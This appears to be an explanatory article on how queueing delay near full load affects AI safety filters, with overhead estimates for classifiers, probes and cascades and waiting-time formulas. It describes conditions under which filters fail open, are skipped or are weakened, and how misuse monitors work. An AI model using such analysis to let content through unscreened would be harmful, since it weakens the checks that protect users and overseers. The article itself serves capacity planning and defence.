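# Queueing delay near full load and the disabling of safety filters in AI serving

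## What a safety filter does in an AI service, and how queues form

A safety filter is a classifier or other check that screens text entering or leaving an AI model and can block it. An input filter screens the user's prompt, and an output filter screens the model's reply. Companies run these filters alongside the model because a model trained to refuse harmful requests still answers some of them. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers that monitor the inputs and outputs of its Claude models in real time and block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

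A filter is a program, often a smaller language model, and it needs processor time, so queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting for service, applies to it. Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish telephone engineer, pioneered the field in the early 1900s while studying switches that could carry only a fixed number of calls, as Wu recounts in *Queuing models* (2026), a lecture for a transportation course at MIT. A standard result is that waits grow slowly while servers have plenty of idle time and very fast as they approach full load. Long waits may therefore give operators of a heavily loaded AI service a reason to disable its filter. The wait a filter adds can be calculated, but finding out whether filters are disabled because of it requires evidence of what people and software have done.

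### The path of one request

When a person types a question into a chatbot with both kinds of filter, the message goes to the input filter first. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that Amazon's cloud service checks the prompt against every policy the customer has configured, running the checks in parallel to save time. If the prompt violates a policy, the user gets a preset message instead of a reply from the model.

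A safety check can take very little time. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter for AI agents, reports a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds per check and a 90th percentile of 57 to 61 milliseconds, at loads of 5 to 50 checks per second. These figures exclude the network and the surrounding application. The filter spends nearly all of its time reading because its whole answer, allow or block, is a single token (the word or piece of a word in which a language model reads and writes). Other filters need far more computation, such as OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, which reasons through a written policy before it gives a verdict. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), this takes enough time and computing power that the company uses smaller classifiers to choose what the tool reviews.

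An approved prompt joins the queue for the model. Once a server has room, it reads the prompt (prefill) and then writes the reply one token at a time (decode). Ramani and Tantawi (2026), in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*, divide the time to first token into the wait in the queue, prefill, and the time to produce one token. Decode usually takes longest. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, examined 6.12 billion requests made over a year on one commercial platform. They found that the time to first token was usually only a fraction of the total response time, which ranged from under a second to tens of seconds.

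The output filter then checks the reply, and when it runs can matter more to the user than how fast it runs. If it checks only complete replies, the user sees nothing until the model finishes generating. A reply that takes 20 seconds to generate leaves the screen blank for at least that long, even if the filter itself takes only 50 milliseconds.

A request can therefore wait for a free server before the input filter, before the model and before the output filter. vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, records queue time, prefill time and decode time separately, so an operator can see which has grown. A filter that runs outside vLLM needs its own timers.

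### Inline and asynchronous, fail-open and fail-closed

An inline check must finish before the service passes on the content it covers. An asynchronous check runs while content is already reaching the user, so it can only stop what follows. Amazon offers both for streamed replies. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains that, by default, the service holds each chunk of the reply until the scan finishes. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately, so harmful text may reach the user before the filter catches it. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a guide to the company's guardrails library, similarly describes the default, which waits for every check, as "safe" and streaming as "fast" but less safe.

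Sometimes a filter gives no verdict because it has crashed or run out of time. A fail-open service then delivers the content unscreened, and a fail-closed service withholds it. Azure OpenAI fails open and completes the request without filtering, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, whereas Redpanda's AI gateway fails closed and rejects the request. Security engineers have long distrusted failing open. *CWE-636*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, attributes theAI-independent practice to a wish to "fail functional", meaning to keep the product working and limit administration and support costs.

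### Why a queue forms before the servers are full

A few quantities describe any queue. The arrival rate, λ, is the number of requests that arrive per unit of time. The service time, S, is the time a server spends working on one request. The service rate, μ, is the number of requests one server can finish per unit of time if it never runs out of work, so μ = 1/S. The waiting time is the time a request spends in the queue before work on it starts, and it excludes S. Utilisation, ρ, is the work arriving per unit of time divided by the work the servers can do in that time. With c identical servers,

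ρ = λ / (cμ) = λS / c.

Wu's lecture uses the example of an airport checkpoint with two X-ray machines. A passenger takes 45 seconds to go through and another arrives every 25 seconds on average, so utilisation is 45 / (2 × 25), or 90%. The queue settles to a finite average length if utilisation is below 100%, and otherwise grows without limit unless the system caps its length and turns arrivals away.

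A queue forms even though the machines are idle a tenth of the time, because arrivals or service times are irregular. Wu points out that no queue would form if arrivals were perfectly even and service times equal. In a simple example, one server handles one request at a time and takes 4 seconds for each. (Real language-model servers work on many requests together, but the mechanism is the same.) Five requests arrive in 25 seconds, so the server has 20 seconds of work and a utilisation of 80%. If they arrive exactly 5 seconds apart, none has to wait. The table shows the same five requests arriving in two bunches, with all times in seconds.

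| Request | Arrives | Work starts | Work ends | Wait | Wait with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 3.8 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 12 | 6 | 7.6 |
| D | 14 | 14 | 18 | 0 | 0.4 |
| E | 15 | 18 | 22 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Mean | | | | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The server is idle from second 12 to second 14 and from second 22 to second 25. Unfinished work stays in the queue, but the server cannot save those five idle seconds for when B and C are waiting.

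The last column adds a filter that runs on the same server and takes 0.8 seconds per request. Work increases by 20% and utilisation reaches 96%, but the mean wait increases by a third. B and C wait longer because the requests ahead of them take longer. D, which previously found the server empty, now also waits because C does not finish until second 14.4, so the first bunch of requests now delays the second. If the requests had arrived at even 5-second intervals, the filter would have caused no waiting.

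Real requests tend to arrive in bunches. A common measure of this irregularity is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their mean. It is 0 for perfectly even arrivals and 1 for a Poisson process, the standard model of requests that arrive independently at random. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of language-model traffic in production, often found values above 1, though one of its workloads had no bursts throughout the day analysed. Ramani and Tantawi's model assumes Poisson arrivals, and they warn that it underestimates waits for bursty traffic, by more as load nears saturation.

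Waiting time also depends on how requests are assigned to servers. A pool is a group of interchangeable servers that share one queue, so no server is idle while a request waits. Many AI services deliberately give up part of this advantage by sending each turn of a conversation back to the server that handled the earlier turns, because that server has kept its work on the earlier text and doesn't have to repeat it. In *Vesta*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed two hour-long traces under such a rule, with four servers for prefill. Queueing made up 24.8% of the mean time to first token in the trace with 29% average utilisation, and 49.4% in the trace with 45%. Requests waited for one busy server while others had spare capacity. By the textbook formulas, the mean wait in a pool of four servers would be 2.9% and 7.1%, respectively, of the mean wait with four separate queues at those loads.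 Low average utilisation across a fleet of servers is therefore weak evidence that no requests are waiting.

### Little's law

One relation ties these quantities together whatever the pattern of arrivals. Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, is

L = λW,

where L is the average number of requests in the system and W is the average time each spends there, waiting and service together. *Some Important Relationships in Queueing Theory*, a section of Larson and Odoni's textbook *Urban Operations Research* (1981), derives it by counting. Stand at the entrance and count arrivals, then stand at the exit and count departures. The difference at any moment is the number inside. Add up that number over the whole period and the result is the total time that all requests together have spent in the system. Divide the total by the length of the period and you have L; divide it by the number of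 arrivals and you have W. The two averages share a numerator, so they differ only by the factor λ.

In the timeline without the filter, the five requests spend 4, 7, 10, 4 and 7 seconds in the system, a total of 32 seconds. W is 32 / 5 = 6.4 seconds, λ is 5 / 25 = 0.2 requests per second, and L is 0.2 × 6.4 = 1.28 requests, which exactly equals 32 / 25. Little explains in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (2011) that the law holds exactly over a finite observation period, without relying on long-run averages.

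The same calculation works for each part of the system. For the queue alone, 0.2 × 2.4 gives an average of 0.48 requests waiting. For the server alone, 0.2 × 4 gives an average of 0.8 requests in service, which is the utilisation. An operator who logs queue length and arrival rate can therefore divide the average length by the rate to get the mean wait, without knowing how bursty the traffic is or in what order the servers take requests.

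### From added work to a bypassed filter

Practitioners already treat the link between load and missing filters as a fact of life. Guidance from NHIMG, a group that publishes security advice, warns that teams cut back or go around any safety control that costs too much to run. It gives no case and no measurement in support. Spelled out, the argument is a chain:

1. The filter adds work to each request.
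2. The added work raises utilisation.
3. Waits grow non-linearly, by a larger proportion than the work did.
4. Users or operators object to the delay.
5. The filter is bypassed.

The amount of work a filter adds varies widely. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in some launches. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that surveys how the leading developers screen traffic, puts the overhead of Anthropic's classifiers at 23.7% for an early version and about 1% in a later estimate.

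Which servers get busier depends on where the filter runs. A filter on the model's own servers lengthens the model's queue, while one on a separate pool leaves that queue unchanged but can form a queue of its own. According to Zou and colleagues, extra work adds almost no delay on a lightly loaded server but a great deal on a nearly saturated one.

The last two links in the chain can't be derived from a formula. An operator with long queues can bypass the filter, but can also buy more servers, turn some requests away or shrink the filter. People also remove filters for reasons unrelated to queues. A check that takes two seconds is slow even on an idle system, and a filter that blocks harmless questions annoys users whatever the load. So a recorded case supports the chain only if server load was part of the reason for disabling the filter.

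### Three meanings of "disabled"

People use the word for three different situations, and load bears on each of them differently.

A person may switch the filter off, for example when an operator changes a setting or a customer picks a configuration without it. The change applies to all traffic under that setting and lasts until someone reverses it. Because a person made the decision, perhaps with a stated reason, an investigator can ask whether queues influenced it.

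Software may also skip the filter automatically. Under a fail-open rule with a time limit, requests whose check is late go through unscreened, while the filter screens the rest as usual. The key measure is the unscreened share, the fraction of traffic delivered without a completed check. Queueing theory applies most directly here because longer waits at the filter push more checks past the limit, so the unscreened share rises with traffic. A crash can also let requests through unscreened without any queue, so a skipped check is not by itself a sign of overload. In Microsoft's service, the response includes an error message when the filter did not run, so customers can count these cases by checking for that message.

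Finally, designers may weaken the filter from the start to stay within limits on time and computing power. Such a filter is never switched off, but it covers less or acts later. For example, OpenAI sends Safety Reasoner only the content that smaller classifiers pick out, and sometimes runs it asynchronously. *Exstill* argues that nearly every design choice of this sort saves time or computing power but loses something elsewhere; if a lightweight screen runs first, the strong classifier checks only what the screen flags. "Disabled" is a harsh word for this, since a small classifier that reads every message may catch most of what matters. This case belongs with the other two because it comes from the same concern about computing power and delay, and because neither a record of settings nor a count of failed checks would reveal it.

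## Measuring how much work a safety filter adds

The filter overhead, f, is the filter's work divided by the work of serving the model without it. If the model uses 0.4 seconds of processor time per request and the filter uses another 0.02, f is 5%. Published overheads range from a fraction of a percent to more than 20%, but developers calculate them differently. Some count arithmetic operations, some multiply token counts by prices, and some time real servers. An operator who wants to predict the effect on a queue needs the value of f for their own traffic.

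### Running the same traffic with and without the filter

The direct method is to record a sample of real requests and replay it twice on the same hardware, once with the filter off and once with it on. In both runs, the requests should arrive fast enough that the servers never run out of work. The operator then counts completed requests per second. If the rate is X₀ without the filter and X₁ with it,

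f = X₀ / X₁ − 1.

A drop from 50 requests per second to 40 is a 20% loss of throughput but a 25% overhead, because each request now takes up 1/40 of a second instead of 1/50.

If the filter has its own servers, the model's throughput doesn't change, so this comparison doesn't measure any of the filter's work. The operator then has to load each pool of servers to its limit separately. Suppose 80 GPUs (the processors that run most large language models) can serve 200 requests per second, and 4 GPUs of the same type can filter 200 per second. The model uses 0.4 GPU-seconds per request and the filter uses 0.02, so f is again 5%.

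When a filter blocks a prompt, the model doesn't have to answer it, so the filter's overhead looks smaller than it is. To keep runs with and without the filter comparable, the operator can let the filter reach its verdicts without acting on them, which engineers call a shadow deployment. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a filter this way on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

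An overhead of 1% is hard to detect in a replay. If throughput varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2%, the operator needs 32 runs with the filter and 32 without it to bring the standard error of the difference down to half a percentage point. When the overhead is this small, logging the processor time the filter uses is more practical.

The count also has to cover every processor, including any added to run the filter. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a small monitor on Beam, a large language model from Reflection AI. With 64 simultaneous users, output throughput fell by only 0.6%, but the monitor ran on an additional GPU. Hardware per unit of output would rise by 13% if the model occupied 8 GPUs (9/8 divided by 0.994), and by about 2% if it occupied 64. These are upper limits on the added work,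 since a monitor with about 350,000 trainable parameters probably leaves most of a GPU idle.

### Why latency on an idle system is a different quantity

An operator can also send a single request to an idle server and see how much longer it takes with the filter on. This measures how much longer one user waits, but not how much processor time the filter takes away from other users. One filter can add more delay than another while using less processor time.

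In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compare several ways to screen prompts. One is a separate classifier that needs about 25% as much computation as the model it guards. It need not delay the first token, because it is smaller than the model and can process the prompt at the same time. Another appends a question about harmfulness to the prompt and examines the model's internal state after the model has processed the question. This adds about 3% to the computation, but it can delay the reply because the model has extra text to process. An operator who chose between them by latency on an idle system could therefore pick the one that adds about eight times as much computation.

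NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* shows a similar divergence in a test of the company's own software. The first layer of filtering added about half a second to the average response and raised the detection of policy violations from 75% to 83%. Further layers raised detection towards 99% and added very little latency, but throughput gradually fell. Checks that run side by side would produce this pattern, because the user waits only for the slowest check while the processors have to run all of them.

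Idle latency can also exaggerate the work a filter adds. A GPU that handles one check at a time leaves much of its capacity unused, and under load it can process many checks together. A server that takes 50 milliseconds to run a check when idle can therefore handle more than 20 checks per second under load.

### The 23.7% estimate

Anthropic's best-known overhead figure, 23.7%, dates from early 2025 and is based on token prices. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies, both trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chatbot, with prompts averaging 19,323 tokens and replies averaging 607. They calculated how many tokens each model would read and write, multiplied those counts by Anthropic's public prices per token, and divided the classifiers'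 cost by Sonnet's.

This number is an estimate based on prices, which only roughly approximate work, and not a measurement from a loaded server. It assumes an efficient implementation in which the output classifier reads each finished reply once, but the real system checks replies while the model is still writing them.

The result also depends heavily on the traffic. The classifiers read everything but write almost nothing, while the model has to both read the prompt and write the reply. Let N be the number of tokens in the prompt and M the number in the reply. Let r be the classifiers' cost of reading a token relative to the model's, and k the model's cost of writing a token relative to reading one. Then

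f ≈ r(N + M) / (N + kM).

If k is 5, an overhead of 23.7% at the average lengths above implies that r is about 0.27. For a short chat with 500 tokens each way, the same classifiers would add about 9%, because writing the reply makes up a larger share of the model's work. An operator who uses the 23.7% in a capacity plan without checking prompt and reply lengths could misjudge the overhead by a factor of more than two.

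The formula also shows why the classifier's size matters so much. An earlier prototype used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard Sonnet, so r was 1. With the long prompts in the sample, f would have been about 89%. Sharma and colleagues switched to Haiku partly to reduce this overhead.

### Converting a share of compute into an overhead

OpenAI reports the cost of its Safety Reasoner as a share of total compute, which has a different denominator from f. If safety work takes a share s of the total and serving the model takes the rest,

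f = s / (1 − s).

The 16% share that OpenAI reported in October 2025 is therefore an overhead of 0.16 / 0.84, or about 19%. Anthropic's 23.7% overhead converts to a 19% share, so the two companies' figures are closer than they look. If OpenAI's total also includes work other than serving the model and safety reasoning, its overhead relative to the model alone is above 19%.

The 16% is the highest figure from some launches, so it is a poor guide to the usual figure. OpenAI often begins a launch with stricter policies and relatively large amounts of compute for safety reasoning, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks, so capacity planners can expect f to be highest just after a launch. The tool also checks image generation and the video model Sora 2, evaluating outputs step by step as the model produces them.

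### The average cost of a two-stage cascade

Engineers call it a cascade when a cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to an expensive one, as OpenAI's small classifiers do for Safety Reasoner. If the first stage costs C₁ per request, the second costs C₂, and the first stage escalates a fraction e of requests, the average cost is

C = C₁ + eC₂.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use this formula for harmless requests only, on the assumption that harmful ones are a negligible part of normal traffic.

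The first cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++* had a first stage that used about one-third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If C₂ is the second stage's compute per request, the cascade used an average of 0.33C₂ + 0.10C₂, or 0.43C₂. The first stage accounted for 77% of this, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also report. It used most of the compute because it processed all the traffic, so making the second stage more efficient would have saved little.

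By the formula, this cascade uses 2.3 times less compute than running the second stage on all traffic. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the design it replaced, but a newer second-stage classifier alone accounted for a factor of 3, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade. The gap between 1.8 and 2.3 may come from rounding or from work in the cascade that the formula omits. Either way, updating the classifier and its software saved more compute than adding a stage.

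### Reading the model's own activations

The first stage can need far less computation if it uses a language model's activations instead of reading the text. Activations are large sets of internal numbers that the model computes as it processes text and normally discards. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. A probe can be small because the model has already done the hard part of interpreting the text.

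Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared such methods with separate classifiers of several sizes, on prompts seeking instructions for biological weapons. A probe with a moving average of its scores added about 0.1% overhead and performed better than a separate classifier with 2% overhead but worse than one with 9%. A copy of the model's last layer, retrained as a classifier, added about 4.25% overhead and slightly outperformed a separate classifier with 25%. The 0.1% and 4.25% are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. The prompts came from attackers who were trying to beat other classifiers, so people who deliberately attacked the probes might have done better.

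*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes adding a probe to a working system. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while the smaller Gemma 3 4B, run as a separate classifier, would need about 8 billion, so C₁ is practically zero. In the shadow deployment, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, which made the average added work 0.055C₂. The earlier cascade, whose second stage was built from the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, added 0.43C₂. The ratio is 7.9, which agrees with the roughly eightfold reduction they report.

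The 40-fold reduction in compute reported in the paper's abstract is not relative to the 23.7% overhead, so it is wrong to divide 23.7% by 40 and get 0.6%. The table shows each system's compute relative to the previous generation, which used separate input and output classifiers. The third column converts these figures to overheads by assuming that 100 corresponds to 23.7%. A vulnerability here means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

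| System | Relative compute | Approximate f | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 23.7% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 35.6% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 6.6% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.0051 |

The exchange classifier reads each reply together with the prompt that produced it. This halved the rate of successful attacks but increased compute use by 50%. The 40-fold figure compares the final system with the exchange classifier (150 / 3.5 = 43). Compared with the previous generation, the reduction is 29-fold, which lowers the overhead from 23.7% to about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4.

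The conversion is approximate. The systems guarded different models, and f is a fraction of the guarded model's work, so the same filter has a larger f on a model that does less work. The previous-generation system in the table also used a smaller output classifier than the one in the 23.7% estimate. Even so, the results are strong evidence that a filter can add much less work without being weaker, since the system in the table that added the least work was also the hardest to break.

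The 1% overhead is an average that depends on the escalation rate. The figures in the table imply that running the second stage on every request would add about 15% to the model's work. If the probe escalated 20% of traffic instead of 5.5%, f would rise to about 3%. This could happen during a coordinated attack, or on a service for scientists, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Operators should therefore log the escalation rate continuously, because a change in what users ask can increase the filter's load even if the number of requests stays the same.

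Tests on prepared data can be misleading for the same reason. On a set of attacks and other exchanges, a probe followed by a classifier reduced computation by a factor of 100 compared with the classifier alone, and blocked attacks better. On live traffic, an escalation rate of 5.5% reduces computation by a factor of about 18.

Later probes are more accurate. Alfano and colleagues built a monitor that keeps a running memory of the conversation instead of scoring each token separately. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages in long sessions of computer work, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the large model Kimi K3 to read the text. Both monitors' thresholds allowed them to flag up to 5% of a set of harmless sessions. That limit is a hundred times the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's final system, although the harmless sessions were deliberately difficult. A monitor that flags this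 many sessions may be better suited to the first stage of a cascade than to blocking replies by itself. In that case, f must also include the second stage's work.

A model can also assess a conversation itself, reusing the work it did to reply. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies and asks for a compact safety assessment. The server still holds the results of reading the conversation, so the only extra work is to read the instruction and write a few tokens. On Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the assessment comes after the reply, it can help investigators find misuse but cannot replace an inline output filter.

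### What guard-model benchmarks measure

Operators who don't build their own filters can use ready-made guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares many of them on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the tested models, but says it conducted the analysis independently. The benchmark tested only prompts, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models screen replies.

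The benchmark's main measure of accuracy is the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. OpenAI's own tests show that a larger guard model doesn't necessarily score higher. In its *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters both scored 82.9% on the company's 2022 moderation dataset. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts that Artificial Analysis also uses, the smaller version scored 79.9% and the larger one 79.3%. An operator with similar traffic would have little reason to pay for the larger model.

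To measure latency, Artificial Analysis sent each model 450 prompts, one at a time. It ran the models on recent NVIDIA GPUs and timed them on the same machine, except for OpenAI's moderation service, which it had to reach over the internet. These times help an operator estimate the delay on an idle system, but they can't be converted into f because they don't show how many checks a busy GPU can complete per second. The firm wants future benchmarks to report throughput as well.

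An operator also can't infer latency from a model's size. Wizwand's *Inference Latency on Multi-turn Adversarial Defense Latency Benchmark*, a collated list of results from February 2026, gives 43 milliseconds for Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, but 64 for Qwen3Guard and 125 for Granite Guardian, which have 8 billion each. The list gives the same GPU even for commercial cloud services, so the times are a rough guide at best. One plausible reason for the differences is the length of each model's verdict.

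Some guard models can reason before they answer, which affects work as well as latency. When Sharma and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason about prompts and replies, it wrote an average of 233 tokens per prompt and 250 per reply. In the short chat above, with 500 tokens each way and each written token counted as five times the work of a read one, that much reasoning would more than triple the classifiers' work. With prompts of 19,323 tokens, it would add only about 12%. An operator who wants to use a reasoning mode should therefore measure f with that mode on and with prompts of realistic length.

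## Calculating the waiting time before and after the filter is added

An operator who knows f can calculate how the filter affects waiting time. The calculation is simplest for one server with one queue, and a large pool of servers requires one more formula. In both cases, the effect depends far more on how busy the servers already are than on the size of the filter.

### One server with random arrivals

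Suppose that requests arrive as a Poisson process and that service times follow an exponential distribution, with many short requests and a few long ones. This is called the M/M/1 queue. With exponential service times, the expected time remaining on a request is still S, however long the server has already spent on it. A new request therefore waits an average of S for every request already in the system, including the one in progress.

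Let W_q be the mean waiting time, so that the mean total time in the system is W_q + S. Requests that arrive at random find, on average, L requests ahead of them, where L is the average number in the system. This gives two equations:

W_q = LS

L = λ(W_q + S)

The second is Little's law. Substituting it into the first, and writing ρ for λS, gives W_q = ρ(W_q + S), and therefore

W_q = S · ρ / (1 − ρ).

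The mean wait equals one service time at 50% utilisation, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. The slope of this curve is

dW_q/dρ = S / (1 − ρ)².

One extra percentage point of utilisation adds 0.04 service times to the wait at 50%, 0.26 at 80% and 5 at 95%.

Zou and colleagues built this slope into a scheduler for language-model servers. When choosing a server for a request, the scheduler penalizes any placement that creates extra work, and the penalty rises with congestion. In a replay of 8,030 requests, the mean time in the queue was 0.91 seconds without the penalty and 0.49 seconds with it.

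### How variability lengthens the wait

Real service times are seldom exponential, but for other distributions only R, the mean time left on the request in service, has to be recalculated. A new request waits an average of S for each request in the queue and, with probability ρ, a further R for the one in service. The queue holds λW_q requests on average, so W_q = ρW_q + ρR, which gives W_q = ρR / (1 − ρ).

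R is more than half of S whenever service times vary, because a new request is more likely to arrive during a long request than a short one. Suppose half of all requests take 1 second and half take 9. The mean is 5 seconds, but the server spends 90% of its busy time on the long requests. A new request that finds the server busy therefore waits an average of 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 4.1 seconds for the current request to finish. If every request took 5 seconds, this wait would average 2.5 seconds.

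In general, R = S(1 + c_s²)/2, where c_s is the coefficient of variation of the service times (their standard deviation divided by their mean). Substituting this gives the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which Felix Pollaczek published in 1930:

W_q = S · ρ/(1 − ρ) · (1 + c_s²)/2.

In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) read the waiting-time formula as a product of congestion, variability and service time. If service times are exponential, their coefficient of variation, c_s, is 1 and the formula gives the M/M/1 result. The wait is half as long if all service times are identical, since c_s is then 0.

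By the formula, a filter that runs rare but lengthy checks lengthens the average wait more than one that spreads the same work evenly across requests. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (Ozbas and Bastopcu, 2026) uses the formula to decide how long a model should reason about each type of question. The paper's derivative shows that a second added to a long request lengthens the average wait by more than a second added to a short one. For a server with exponential service times at 80% utilisation, a filter that adds 5% to the work raises the mean wait from 4S to 5.3S if it takes 0.05S on every request. The mean wait rises to 5.9S if the filter instead takes 5S on a random one request in a hundred and no time on the rest.

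The remaining assumption is that arrivals form a Poisson process. For independent gaps of any distribution, the usual estimate is Kingman's approximation:

W_q ≈ S · ρ/(1 − ρ) · (c_a² + c_s²)/2.

Here c_a is the coefficient of variation of the gaps between arrivals, which is 1 for Poisson arrivals. If c_a is 2 and c_s is 1, the wait is 2.5 times the M/M/1 figure, or 10 service times at 80% utilisation.

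Li and Goldberg (2017), in *Simple and explicit bounds for multi-server queues with 1/(1-ρ) scaling*, give John Kingman's related result from 1962, an upper limit that the mean wait cannot exceed:

W_q ≤ λ(σ_A² + σ_S²) / (2(1 − ρ)),

where σ_A and σ_S are the standard deviations of the gaps and of the service times. The limit becomes exact as utilisation approaches 100%. For the M/M/1 queue it gives 5.1S at 80%, where the true wait is 4S, and 100S at 99%, where the true wait is 99S. Both the limit and the approximation assume that each gap is independent of the last. Traffic that stays high for minutes at a time breaks this assumption, and the wait can then be much longer than the formula suggests.

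### The same server with a filter

A filter that runs on the model's server, one step after the other, raises the service time from S to S(1 + f) and utilisation from ρ to ρ(1 + f). The M/M/1 wait becomes

W_q = S(1 + f) · ρ(1 + f) / (1 − ρ(1 + f)).

The table gives this wait in units of the original S. The two overheads are Anthropic's recent and early figures, though both are for particular systems and traffic.

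| Utilisation without the filter | Wait, no filter | Wait, f = 1% | Wait, f = 23.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.03 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 2.4 | 8.0 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 4.3 | 118 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 10.1 | grows without limit |

At load ρ, each 1% of overhead from a small filter lengthens the wait by about 1 + 1/(1 − ρ) per cent, which is 3% at half load and 6% at 80% load. An operator is unlikely to notice either increase, so the 1% column gives little support to the idea that queueing delay leads operators to remove a modern, efficient filter. The filter with 23.7% overhead doubles the wait at half load and makes the server unusable at 80%.

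The figure of 118 is very sensitive to the initial utilisation. With the same filter, the wait is 53 service times if utilisation was 79% before the filter was added, and 292 if it was 80.5%. The figure also depends on the assumption that the filter takes longer on longer requests. If the check takes the same time on every request, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives 97. Few operators know their utilisation to within a percentage point, so they can safely conclude only that the queue is close to collapse.

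The increase can also be expressed per millisecond of filter time. At a fixed arrival rate, lengthening every request by a small amount lengthens the mean M/M/1 wait by

1/(1 − ρ)² − 1

times that amount. The multiplier is 3 at 50% utilisation, 24 at 80% and 99 at 90%. On a server that takes 2 seconds per request and is 80% busy, a 20-millisecond check adds about half a second of waiting.

Bartolucci and Vivo model people who review AI-written drafts while other tasks queue for their attention. Because checking causes more delay when the queue is congested, the best policy in those periods is to pass more drafts unchecked and spend less time on many of those still reviewed. This supports the idea that load can lead sensible people to check less. The result depends on weighing delay against missed errors, so it doesn't apply where a check is compulsory, and it concerns human reviewers rather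 than software filters.

### The highest load a server can carry with a filter

The queue settles only if ρ(1 + f) is below 1, so the utilisation without the filter must be below

1 / (1 + f).

The limit is 80.8% when f is 23.7% and 99.0% when f is 1%. For a company that reports safety work as a share s of total compute, the limit is 1 − s. OpenAI reported a share of 16% for some launches, which gives a limit of 84%. The limit depends only on average work, so neither smoother traffic nor a larger pool at the same utilisation can raise it.

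Waits stay short only if a server runs well below the limit. To hold the mean wait at 4S after adding the 23.7% filter, an operator with one server at 80% would have to cut requests by 23%, which would reduce the model's own work to 62% of capacity.

### A pool of 100 servers

Large AI services run many copies of a model. If any free server can take the next request, the wait is far shorter than the single-server formula predicts. For this case, the Erlang C formula gives the probability that every server is busy when a new request arrives, assuming Poisson arrivals and exponential service times.

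The calculation starts from the offered load, a = λS, which is the average number of servers the work would keep busy. With c servers, ρ = a/c. The textbook formula contains a^c and c!, which overflow a computer's ordinary number format when the pool is large. van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, give a relation that avoids this problem by way of a second quantity, B, the share of requests that a system with no queue would turn away. An operator can compute B by starting with B₀ = 1 and repeating

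B_n = aB_{n−1} / (n + aB_{n−1})

until n reaches c. The probability of waiting, C, and the mean wait are then

C = 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/B)

W_q = C · S / (c(1 − ρ)).

With 100 servers at 80% utilisation, B is 0.4% and C is 2.0%. The mean wait is 0.02 × S/20, or a thousandth of a service time. The next table makes the same comparison for this pool, again in units of the original S.

| Utilisation without the filter | Wait, no filter | Wait, f = 1% | Wait, f = 23.7% |
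|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 0.001 | 0.0013 | 1.04 |
| 90% | 0.022 | 0.028 | grows without limit |

If the pool starts at 80% utilisation, the larger filter raises it to 99%. The mean wait rises from almost nothing to about one service time, or from 10 milliseconds to 10 seconds if a request takes 10 seconds. Users would notice this delay, but with a single server under the same load they would wait nearly 20 minutes.

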